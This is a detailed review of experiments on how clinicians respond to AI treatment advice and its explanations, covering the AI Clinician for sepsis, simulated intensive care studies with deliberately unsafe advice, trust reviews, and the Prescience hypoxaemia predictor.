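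Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this came from a different model and a single hand-picked patient. They wrote that the no-drug policy scored well because the method could test it only on patients who had received no drugs, and those patients were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited from the same bias, because on average it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

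The reply explains the odd result, but it also confirms that the method can rank an obviously bad policy above real doctors. The AI Clinician differs from the no-drug policy because it recommends more vasopressor, but this doesn't show that its own score is accurate. The reply also stresses that the model avoids rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of past decisions matched its advice. In the other 237, about a third of the total, 5% or fewer did.

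Some of the developers later checked the model for plainly dangerous choices. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four, including giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors had made one of these choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, and the model would have done so at 20,079, about 7% fewer. This is reassuring, but it is only weak evidence about the rest of the model's advice. Both this paper and the 2019 reply describe the system as a proof of concept that was not ready for use on patients.

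### Four patients and four displays

Sivaraman and colleagues chose the AI Clinician because it was the best-known model of its kind. They retrained it on 18,143 patients from a newer version of the same hospital database, and its estimated value was 83.8, within the original range of 80 to 90. This estimate came from the disputed method, so the clinicians were right not to assume that the advice was good.

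The participants, all from one large academic hospital system, were 15 attending physicians (the most senior doctors on the unit), six advanced practice providers and three doctors in specialist training. Each reviewed four real patient cases during a video call of 20 to 50 minutes. They decided separately whether to increase, decrease or maintain the doses of fluid and vasopressor. The researchers called the model "Sepsis-AI" in case any participants knew of the controversy.

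They deliberately picked moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done for patients in the same state:

| Patient | Model's advice | Original clinician's decision | Majority of attendings without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 76, on a ventilator, low blood pressure | No change in fluid, more vasopressor | More fluid, no change in vasopressor | More fluid, no change in vasopressor |
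| Woman, 39, diabetes and poor kidney function | More fluid, more vasopressor | More fluid, no change in vasopressor | More fluid, no change in vasopressor |
| Man, 74, heart failure, high vasopressor dose | More fluid, less vasopressor | More fluid, less vasopressor | More fluid, less vasopressor |
| Woman, 63, low blood pressure after both treatments | More fluid, no change in vasopressor | No change in fluid, more vasopressor | More fluid, no change in vasopressor |

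For the last two patients, the attendings' majority choice turned out to match the model's, so a clinician who ignored the model could easily end up agreeing with it.

The clinicians saw the patients in random order but the displays in a fixed order. They made the first decision without advice, the second with a sentence of advice, and the third with the advice and a SHAP chart of five variables. For the fourth, they saw the advice and a bar chart that ranked five possible treatments by the model's score. Each bar's colour showed how often past clinicians had chosen that treatment.

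### What the SHAP chart explained

The AI Clinician assigns the patient to one of the 750 states, then recommends the treatment with the highest value in that state. The SHAP chart explained only the assignment to a state, and only indirectly. For each state, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict whether a patient belonged to it, and used SHAP to find the variables that contributed most to that prediction.

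The chart could therefore help explain why the model had grouped this patient with certain others, but not why it recommended vasopressors for that group. If the past patients in that state had done better on fluid alone, the recommendation would have changed but the chart would have stayed the same. Clinicians therefore couldn't use the chart to tell whether a recommendation was sound.

Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that explaining only the grouping may have limited the chart's usefulness. Explaining the choice of treatment would have required a different kind of model or an accurate simulation of how patients respond. They also say they preferred this combination of classifier and SHAP because it gave shorter and more "clinically sensible" explanations than the alternatives. That is understandable for a display, but an explanation that looks sensible to a doctor may not be the one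 that best describes the model.

### Higher ratings, little change in decisions

On 7-point scales, the clinicians still rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with text alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43), and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive (0.51 to 1.66). But when they were asked directly how confident they were in each treatment choice, their answers did not differ significantly between displays.

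The clinicians' decisions changed little when they saw the model's advice. They matched the model on both fluid and vasopressor about 42% of the time in every display with advice, compared with 33% without it. Each figure is based on 24 decisions, so the difference is two matches (10 versus 8).

Even the 42% overstates the model's influence. Clinicians made 72 decisions with advice across the three displays, and about 30 fully matched the model's recommendation. Only six of those differed from the attendings' majority choice, so the other 24 or so must have come from the two patients for whom the majority and the model agreed. For the two patients where the majority and the model disagreed, clinicians fully followed the advice in about one in six decisions.

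Full agreement with the attendings' majority was 63% without advice and 50% with it. This difference is weak evidence that the model pulled people away from good practice, because the majority came from the attendings' own decisions without advice, so those decisions were bound to match it fairly well. With 15 attendings spread over four patients, each majority also rests on only about four people. Of the 36 decisions with advice that differed from the majority, 30 did not match the model's advice either. Some of these may have been compromises between the two, and others may have had nothing to do with the advice.

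The fixed order also makes the ratings harder to interpret. Everyone saw the SHAP chart after the plain text, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the tool. Clinicians rated the cases 1.08 points more difficult with the last display than with the first. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people more to think about, which fits several comments, but tiredness could have had the same effect.

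Explanations may still have affected decisions, even though agreement held steady at 42%. With 10 matches out of 24, the 95% confidence interval for a single display runs from about 25% to about 60%, so a SHAP chart could have raised or lowered agreement considerably without this study detecting it.

### Ignoring, negotiating, considering and trusting

The recordings are more informative than the percentages. Two researchers coded what each clinician said about the three decisions made with advice, and the team sorted the clinicians into four groups.

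Seven clinicians ignored the advice, meaning that nothing they said suggested it had changed a decision. One rejected a recommendation to start a vasopressor because they thought high blood sugar was making the patient lose fluid through the kidneys. The advice still affected how some of the seven thought. For example, another clinician said it had made them think harder about vasopressors, but gave only fluid in the end.

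Twelve clinicians negotiated, accepting some parts of a recommendation and changing or postponing others. One decided to start vasopressors as advised, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and chose to give a little as well. Another had no real objection to the vasopressor but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours. A simple count of agreement would treat that clinician as rejecting the vasopressor advice, although they disagreed only about timing. Even in this group, the model had no apparent influence on half of the 36 decisions.

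Three clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. One was unsure about a patient whose blood pressure was slightly low but whose heart rate was improving, and said, "We can do what the AI recommends." The same clinician rejected outright a vasopressor dose recommended for another patient.

Two of the clinicians trusted the model, accepting at least part of its advice every time. One, an attending with more than ten years in intensive care, looked at the ranked treatments and asked whether a higher score meant that patients had done better. Assuming it did, the attending chose the treatment with the highest score. But the score was the model's estimate of future survival, and Jeter and colleagues had disputed the reliability of such estimates.

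Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because the negotiators saw a range of reasonable treatments and had specific reasons for overriding the model. The negotiators also found the advice more useful, rating it 4.6 on average, compared with 2.8 in the other groups. This view of negotiation is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because it had no correct answer for any patient. The seven clinicians who ignored the model, or the two who trusted it, may have treated their patients best. The groups are also provisional, since each clinician made only three decisions with advice and people do not always say aloud what influenced them.

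### Where the advice clashed with clinical reasoning

The SHAP chart also caused some confusion. For some patients it featured blood urea nitrogen, a measure of a waste product that the kidneys remove. One attending had assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full the circulation is. When the attending saw a change in blood urea nitrogen instead, they spent "a little bit more mental energy" guessing where the recommendation had come from.

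Another clinician asked why low blood urea nitrogen would be a reason to give fluid and not vasopressors, and ended up rejecting the advice. The question was reasonable, because a high level can be a sign of dehydration, which makes a low one seem an odd reason for fluid. In the chart, though, the low level explained only why the patient belonged to a group. The clinician compared the explanation with medical knowledge and acted on the mismatch, as developers hope clinicians will, but the mismatch had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

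Eleven participants wanted information that the model lacked. They would have raised the patient's legs to see whether extra blood returning to the heart improved the circulation, or used bedside ultrasound. One said that disagreeing with the AI about fluid would be a reason to walk into the room and do these tests. Advice that prompts such tests might be valuable even when it is wrong, but the participants were on a video call and could only choose a treatment.

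Clinicians also found the doses implausible. The model's designers had set its five dose levels so that each covered a similar share of past four-hour treatment periods. Patients receive little fluid in most of these periods, so the levels were low. The third was 75 mL over four hours, which one attending compared to "sprinkling water on her". The traditional minimum for a 70 kg patient is 2.1 litres. Four hours was also too long to commit to a dose for unstable patients, because clinicians often give some fluid and check the effect within an hour or two.

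Eight clinicians expected the model to follow the guidelines, and some lost trust in it when it didn't. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," said one. Yet Komorowski and colleagues had built the system to improve on usual care, and it differed from doctors mainly by recommending less fluid and more vasopressor. The recommendations clinicians might have learned from were therefore the ones most likely to look like errors. Without better evidence for the model, suspicion was reasonable, and several participants said that only a credible study of patient outcomes would change their minds.

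Clinicians may be more open to AI advice where guidelines give less direction. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a later study of AI information in sepsis care, participants thought it was unlikely to change decisions that guidelines and hospital policy already dictated. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a similar pattern among five clinicians, who were sceptical of AI advice on the first round of fluid but more receptive to it on later, more complicated choices.

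### Negotiation with an expert panel to judge it

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) addressed two weaknesses of the earlier study, its small sample and its lack of correct answers to compare decisions with. The researchers recruited 228 US critical care physicians and had five experienced specialists rate every possible treatment for six complicated cases. A decision counted as optimal if it was among the top-rated treatments for that patient. The advice came from a new model that looked up similar past patients and compared death rates after each treatment. The study did not use a SHAP chart.

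The model did better than the original clinicians across 6,928 patients, according to weighted importance sampling, but not in some kinds of complicated case. In the six cases, always following its single recommended treatment would have produced an optimal decision only 31.8% of the time. Physicians made optimal decisions 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time when they saw the recommendation. That improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but the physicians clearly did not follow poor advice blindly.

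Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to what they now call advice adaptation, which is close to the earlier idea of negotiation. They arranged the treatments on a grid of fluid against vasopressor and measured how often physicians chose a treatment next to the recommended one. When the advice was poor, the share of these neighbouring choices rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% with it. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The difference between the two shifts was highly significant, although the rise on its own was not significant (p = 0.09). With poor advice, neighbouring choices were also far more likely to be optimal than choices further away.

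This is the best evidence so far that partial acceptance can protect patients from a model's mistakes. But physicians also became more likely to choose the exact treatment recommended, from 8.0% to 26.8%, and this increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good, so there was some overreliance as well as adaptation. The proposed explanation, that discordant advice made people reconsider the case, is based partly on written comments saying so from only seven participants.

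Physicians made optimal decisions significantly less often with the other formats than with a single recommendation. They did so 47.9% of the time when they saw two or three options to consider, and 42.9% of the time when they saw options to avoid. The researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect independent judgement, but several participants found conflicting options frustrating, and many wanted to know what to do rather than what to avoid.

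Neither study asked for an exact dose, so both might have missed a physician who changed from one litre of fluid to 700 mL after seeing the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the original AI Clinician to examine the doses themselves.

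## Intensive care doctors' drug doses and eye movements with explained advice

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* is a 2023 experiment from Imperial College London. Three of its five authors had helped build the AI Clinician. The researchers asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe exact doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The doctors had a median of 11 years' clinical experience, and 31 were consultants, the British equivalent of attendings.

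Each doctor treated 16 patients with sepsis on a computer. The first four were practice, and the other 12 came from a pool of 24 real cases. The think-aloud study had used only moments when the model departed from usual practice. This pool was broader and included some patients for whom the model and the original clinicians had agreed, and others who were typical of the database.

Every doctor treated some patients without advice. For others, they also saw a plot of the doses that past clinicians had given to patients in the same state, which is one of the model's 750 groups of similar patients. For the rest, they saw the model's recommended doses in a line of text, either alone or with a list of five features.

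### What the five features explained

The AI Clinician puts each patient in the state whose average values are closest to the patient's own. To make the list, the researchers used these averages rather than SHAP. They ranked the model's 40 or so variables by how close the patient's value was to the state's average, and showed the top five. They reasoned that the model's advice applies best to a patient who is typical of the state.

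This explanation can rank a variable highly even if it doesn't distinguish the patient's state from the others. Sodium, for example, could top the list for a patient with a normal level, although most patients in most states have one too. The list also leaves out the variables on which the patient differs most from the group, which are the best reasons to doubt that the group's treatment will suit the patient. Like the SHAP chart in the think-aloud study, it explains how the model grouped the patient but not why it chose the dose.

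### The effect on the doses

No doctor saw the same patient twice in the main experiment, so the researchers compared doctors who had seen the same patient under different conditions. They measured how much the doses differed with and without the extra information, and treated 50 mL per hour more and 50 mL per hour less as the same size of shift. This doesn't measure whether the doctors moved towards the advice or whether the new dose was better. As in the think-aloud study, there was no agreed right answer.

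| What the doctors saw | Shift in fluid dose (mL per hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| The model's doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| The model's doses and five features | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

A shift of 70 can be nowhere near significant when a shift of 90 clearly is, because chance alone can produce a shift on this measure. On average, only about 11 doctors saw each patient in each condition, and two groups that small will prescribe somewhat different doses even if the extra information has no effect. The measure ignores direction, so these chance differences do not cancel out, and some of the 90 is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors.

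Adding the explanation had no detectable effect on how much doctors changed their doses. The fluid dose shifted slightly less with the five features than without them, and the vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with and without them. But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If the published standard deviations (83 and 60 mL per hour) describe the spread across the 24 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in fluid shift runs from about 46 mL per hour less with the explanation to about 36 more.

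Doctors who expressed more enthusiasm for AI in four questions before the experiment did not prescribe significantly closer to the model's doses. With advice, doses varied less between doctors when the recommendation was lower than what doctors gave unaided, but more when it was higher, perhaps because some doctors accepted a high dose and others refused it.

### Six patients in a simulation suite

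The same group then moved the task from a computer screen to a simulated intensive care ward and this time included some plainly dangerous advice. Two papers describe the experiment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked. The eye-tracking glasses did not work well enough for the other 19. Senior doctors made up 55% of the full group but only 32% of those with eye-tracking data, so these results mostly describe less experienced doctors.

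Each doctor examined a mannequin with a working vital signs monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the nurse. The doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A large television then showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription. Each doctor did this for six simulated patients with sepsis, and the advice was safe for four and unsafe for two. The first patient always came with safe advice, to build some trust.

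The researchers invented all of the recommendations. They defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. One example was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. When other intensive care doctors tried the cases, 93% of their answers matched the researchers' safe and unsafe labels.

The four explanations appeared together, one in each corner of the screen:

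- a sentence on how much better the model scored its recommended treatment than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death if the doses changed
- the five features that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past patients who had most influenced the model's training

These explanations resemble those that real systems of this type can produce, and they cover much more than the list in the dosing experiment. However, the researchers showed the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. They did this to keep the experiment simple and acknowledge it as a limitation. The limitation is serious because doctors could not tell a sensible dose from a dangerous one from the explanations alone. At best, a doctor might have noticed that an explanation did not fit the dose beside it.

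### How often doctors accepted unsafe advice

The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they would have allowed about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

Festor and colleagues also give a figure of 92% that counts asking for a senior colleague's opinion as catching the unsafe dose. This is reasonable, since a senior doctor would probably have rejected the dose. But it makes the headline comparison of 92% with 29% uneven, because the 29% counts only safe recommendations that doctors would have stopped. Doctors already asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice.

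For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to change their answer. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

The doses themselves are less reassuring. To measure influence, the researchers calculated the weight of advice for each drug:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

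A doctor who starts at 100 mL per hour, sees advice of 300 and settles on 150 has moved a quarter of the way to the advised dose, which is a weight of advice of 0.25. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in this measure between safe and unsafe advice.

A rough calculation from the published averages gives a similar result. After safe advice, doctors changed the vasopressor dose by 0.01 micrograms per kg per minute and ended 0.04 away from the recommendation, covering about a fifth of the gap. After unsafe advice, they changed it by 0.08 and ended 0.30 away, also covering about a fifth. For fluid, they covered about a third of the gap after safe advice and a fifth after unsafe advice. These shares are only approximate because the calculation assumes that the doses moved towards the advice and combines shifts from 38 doctors with remaining gaps from 19.

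Moving a prescription a fifth of the way towards a sensible dose does little harm, but the same shift towards an extreme dose may be harmful. The doctors who refused to let the machine give an unsafe dose may still have moved their own prescriptions towards it. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which gave some protection. An experiment that recorded only whether doctors accepted or rejected the advice would have missed this influence on the dose.

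### Where the doctors looked

Eye-tracking glasses record fixations, the brief moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The researchers measured attention by counting fixations. If the doctors had used the explanations to work out what was wrong with unsafe advice, they should have looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

Fixations on the whole AI screen averaged 704 with safe advice and 962 with unsafe advice, a significant increase of 37% (p = 0.002). Fixations on the explanations rose from an average of 75 to 94, which was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the increase for the whole screen almost entirely to the recommendation itself.

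That may overstate the contrast. An increase from 75 to 94 is 25%, not much smaller than 37%. The researchers also calculated that 19 doctors were too few to reliably detect a difference of this kind. If the averages are for each of the four explanations, the explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The data do not show that doctors turned to the explanations when the advice looked wrong, but they do not rule it out.

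After seeing unsafe advice, the doctors did not look significantly more at the chart or the monitor either. Festor and colleagues took this to mean that nobody was trying to find out why the advice might be unsafe. But the doctors had just examined the patient and told the nurse their own doses. Someone who has prescribed a low dose of vasopressor does not need to reread the chart to be alarmed by a recommendation for several times as much.

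Attention is also hard to interpret, since people may look longer at something because it helps them or because it confuses them. The explanation based on past patients drew the most attention for its size, about six times as much as chance would predict, compared with about three times for the five features. But it also contained the most text, so it took longer to read.

### Useful by the doctors' account

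Doctors in the dosing experiment gave the explanations a low average usefulness rating of about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not prescribe doses closer to the explained advice. Doctors in the simulation rated the explanations much higher overall, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but those who found a particular explanation more useful had not looked at it more. They rated the explanation based on past patients only 1.4, although they had looked at it the most relative to its size.

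The researchers conclude in both cases that self-reports are a poor way to judge an explanation. This is probably right, but the lack of correlations is weaker evidence for it than it appears. In the dosing experiment, each doctor saw the explanation with only about three patients in the main part and gave a single rating at the end. With so little data on each doctor, a real correlation could be hard to detect.

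Comparing the ratings with how closely doctors followed the explained advice is also problematic, because a doctor who would have followed the model anyway gets the same adherence score as one whom the explanation convinced. Another doctor might use the explanation to spot and reject a bad recommendation, and sensibly call the explanation useful. If some doctors use explanations to accept advice and others to reject it, usefulness ratings and adherence could be unrelated even though every rating is accurate. A better test would compare each doctor's rating with the difference between their doses with and without the explanation.

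Still, ratings and decisions also failed to match in the think-aloud study and the antidepressant experiment. These results show that clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to how an explanation affects their decisions, but they don't show that clinicians misreport those opinions.

### Reviews of explanations and trust

Much of the evidence in favour of explanations consists of opinions. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) found ten studies published up to March 2023 that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. In five studies, explanations increased trust. In two they either increased or decreased it, and in three they had no clear effect.

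All ten studies relied on surveys or interviews, and Rosenbacke and colleagues judged each to have at least a moderate risk of bias. One study had two participants, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Only three used tabular data. In one, by Naiseh and colleagues, clinicians working on chemotherapy prescriptions were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Some clinicians skipped long or repetitive explanations.

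*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is a newer, broader review that includes decisions as well as opinions. It covered 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations improved performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse.

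Of the ten studies Jackson and colleagues counted that measured trust or similar attitudes, four found that explanations increased it, three found that they decreased it and three found no change. These results are more even than their conclusion that explanations often increase trust. Whether a change in trust is good depends on whether the advice was right. Two of the decreases occurred when the explanation accompanied wrong advice, which is what a hospital would want. In three other studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

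Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies of AI tools with or without explanations, found a similar imbalance, with 28 studies reporting more trust, confidence or willingness to use the tool and 11 reporting positive changes in what clinicians did. Results look better for medical images, where *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 assessments.

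The survey questions are often simple. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists examples such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" and "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions". Someone could reasonably answer yes to the first because the tool is usually right, a colleague recommended it, or they can easily overrule it.

Another common approach is to ask clinicians about explanations in general. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how an AI generates its outputs increases trust. This measures what clinicians believe would affect them. To test whether explanations actually affect them, researchers have to give some clinicians an explanation and others none.

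Clinicians' opinions are still worth collecting because they can reveal that clinicians do not understand an axis label, find a factor implausible or would resent the extra reading. They may also predict whether a hospital's staff will use an optional tool. But they cannot show whether an explanation changed a dose, or whether the change was good for the patient.

### Why the explanations added so little

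The explanations may have contained nothing relevant to the doctors, which would fit both experiments well. The five features in the dosing experiment described a patient's group, not the dose, and several doctors said some of them made little physiological sense. In the simulation, the explanations were the same for safe and unsafe advice. Neither experiment could therefore show whether an explanation that exposed a real fault would help doctors notice it.

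Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. The dosing experiment found no such effect in intensive care doctors. Experts may be harder to persuade, or the dosing experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

The researchers also suggest that a list of features was too basic. The simulation offers little support for this. Its doctors had four kinds of explanation, including predicted risks of death and examples of past patients, and still did not clearly pay more attention to them when the advice was unsafe. The most detailed explanation was also the least popular. But every condition in the simulation included explanations, so we can't tell whether the richer set affected the doses. Showing all four at once may also have been too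 much to read.

Perhaps the doctors judged the dose directly and didn't need an explanation. They averaged 83 seconds on each patient when the model's advice came with the five features and 79 seconds when it did not, but the difference was not significant. In the simulation, they caught most of the unsafe doses even though the explanations could not have helped them much, and most of their extra attention seems to have gone to the recommendation. They had also already committed to their own doses, so they could easily compare the model's doses with those.

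This explains the extreme cases best. The researchers chose unsafe doses that most intensive care doctors would recognise, and they warn that borderline recommendations might produce different results. A doctor may need more help with a dose that is only slightly too high for a patient with a weak heart. Direct judgement also did not stop doctors' own prescriptions from moving towards unsafe advice.

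The researchers also suggest that the advice alone had already persuaded the doctors as much as anything could, so the explanation could not add to its influence. This seems unlikely, at least in the simulation, where the doctors moved only a fifth to a third of the way to the recommended dose.

If doctors do judge doses directly, they may benefit more from knowing how reliable a recommendation is than which features produced it. Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) argue for this approach in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, which is a letter rather than an experiment. The recommendations in the dosing experiment had no range or measure of certainty. A doctor who wanted 100 mL per hour and saw a recommendation of 200 could not tell whether the model rated 100 nearly as good or much worse.

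Nagendran and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. It has six conditions, in which safe or unsafe advice comes with a good explanation, a poor one or none. The test would be harder if the unsafe doses were less obvious. If good explanations helped doctors reject such doses and poor ones did not, the earlier explanations were probably uninformative. If neither helped, there would be stronger evidence that doctors judge the advice directly.

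## Anaesthetists predicting low blood oxygen and doctors ordering blood for surgery

In the intensive care experiments, explanations made little detectable difference to what doctors prescribed. People who favour explanations often cite two studies of surgical patients that seem to show an effect. In one, anaesthetists predicted dangerous falls in blood oxygen more accurately with help from a system that explained its warnings. In the other, doctors ordering blood before an operation moved their orders closer to a computer's advice when it came with SHAP values, and closer still when it also came with a written clinical explanation.

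### Prescience

During surgery, a clip on the patient's finger usually measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shows a fall only once the fall has begun, so the anaesthetist can't prepare for it. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) described Prescience, a system meant to give earlier warning, in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*. They developed and tested it on the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals, and counted an oxygen saturation of 92% or lower as hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen). Prescience predicted before the operation whether hypoxaemia would occur at any point during it, then repeatedly predicted during the operation whether hypoxaemia would occur in the next five minutes.

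Lundberg and Lee, who had devised SHAP, both worked on Prescience, and the system used the same Shapley values to explain its predictions. It calculated them in log-odds but displayed them as multipliers, since adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. In the paper's example, a patient's odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times the typical odds. This is the product of four multipliers: 0.75 for a normal pulse, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath), 1.9 for a high body mass index, and 1.2 for everything else. Unlike many SHAP charts, this display doesn't require an anaesthetist to know what a log-odds unit is.

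Prescience used several versions of each vital sign, such as its average over the past few seconds and over the past few minutes. Because these inputs are closely related, the researchers combined them into one factor in the display.

### Five anaesthetists and recorded operations

To test Prescience, Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthetists on a web page. The test included 198 predictions before an operation and 523 during one. One group of anaesthetists had Prescience's help on about half of the predictions, and the other group had it on the rest, so nobody saw the same case both with and without help. They gave each prediction as a relative risk, such as 3.4 for a patient at 3.4 times the normal risk.

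The researchers scored the answers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case followed by hypoxaemia received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case that was not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time during the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
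| In the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvement with help was large and statistically significant for both kinds of prediction (p < 0.0001). But the p-values came from resampling the cases, not the doctors, so they are some evidence that these five people would also have improved on other cases, and much weaker evidence that other anaesthetists would improve. The 2018 journal version credits five of its authors with performing the web-based experiments, so the participants may have been members of the research team.

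The anaesthetists' unaided scores were surprisingly close to guessing, and the set-up may partly explain this. They saw only the electronic record, and could not observe the patient or surgeon or hear the ventilator. Another team had also been treating the patients at the time. If an anaesthetist recognised a danger that this team had also recognised and prevented, the anaesthetist's prediction of low blood oxygen would count as wrong. Prescience was trained on records of usual care, so it could learn which dangers teams usually averted.

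The researchers left out ambiguous cases. For the test during surgery, they used only moments when saturation had been at least 95% for ten minutes and then either fell clearly within the next five minutes or stayed at 95% or above for the next ten. About a third of these moments came just before hypoxaemia, and about half of the operations in the other test included it. Choosing cases this way makes the comparison cleaner, but a hospital cannot use the resulting AUC to work out how many false alarms to expect in an ordinary week.

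### The score and the explanation came together

The anaesthetists had either no help or a risk score with an explanation. None of them saw the score alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score and how much from the explanation.

The displayed risk alone could easily account for all of the anaesthetists' improvement. Prescience showed the risk relative to normal, and the anaesthetists answered on much the same scale. Anyone who ignored the explanation and always entered the model's number would have scored 0.83 before surgery and 0.81 during it, better than the anaesthetists did with help. On average, help closed about 70% of the gap between the anaesthetists' unaided score and the model's before surgery, and 80% during surgery. Doctors who moved their estimates most of the way towards the model's accurate ones would produce the same pattern without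 an explanation.

Lundberg and colleagues note that the anaesthetists did worse than the model, and that an anaesthetist who moved away from its estimate was more likely to be wrong than right. They might have beaten the model if the explanations had shown them which predictions to distrust. But this isn't strong evidence against the explanations, because the anaesthetists had the same recorded data as the model and little else to correct it with. In an operating theatre, they might also know that the surgeon was about to press on a lung or that a tube had kinked.

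The explanations may also have helped anaesthetists in some cases and misled them in others. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third condition with the score alone, and a separate analysis of the cases Prescience got wrong.

The publicity gave the explanations more credit than the experiment supports. The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) includes a comment that telling doctors why the system has flagged a risk "enables the doctor to make better treatment decisions". The experiment measured predictions about recorded patients, not treatment decisions. According to the same article, the team planned further refinements before any use in operating rooms, and the paper calls for trials during live surgery.

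### From a contribution to a preventable event

Lundberg and colleagues estimated that if anaesthetists currently anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events, they could anticipate 30% with Prescience, or about 2.4 million more a year in the United States. They assumed the 15% figure and extrapolated the rest from five people looking at recordings.

They add that many of these events may be preventable, because about 20% of the model's risk prediction depends on drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls. This assumes that factors contributing to the prediction also cause the events, but anaesthetists may choose a setting because a patient is already in trouble. For example, patients receiving a lot of oxygen had a higher predicted risk, and the researchers suggest this may reflect how ill those patients were. It is not a reason to turn the oxygen down. The preprint's summary called the events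 "attributable to modifiable factors", whereas the journal version describes them only as associated with such factors.

The researchers knew that treatment could distort the predictions. They argue that clear explanations would let an anaesthetist notice when the model was basing its risk estimate on the anaesthetist's own actions. This use is sensible and more specific than "building trust", but the experiment did not test it.

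Some of the factors the model used would have been little use to an anaesthetist even if explained perfectly. Its predictions before surgery relied heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in, probably because one was a major trauma centre. Four anaesthetists had separately listed the factors they considered most important, and lung disease came second and asthma fourth in their combined list. The records captured neither well, so neither showed up as important in the model. An anaesthetist who saw no bar for asthma could not conclude that the patient's asthma was harmless.

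Many other prediction models have followed Prescience. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, reviewed work published up to March 2026 and found that SHAP had become the dominant method of explanation in the field. They also found that the models consistently outperform conventional scoring tools but are still largely unused at the bedside.

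### Three ways to present advice on blood orders

Before an operation, a doctor decides how much blood to have ready. Having too little can endanger a patient who bleeds heavily, but setting aside more than needed ties up a scarce supply. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each written patient case, they made a decision, saw a decision support system's advice, and decided again.

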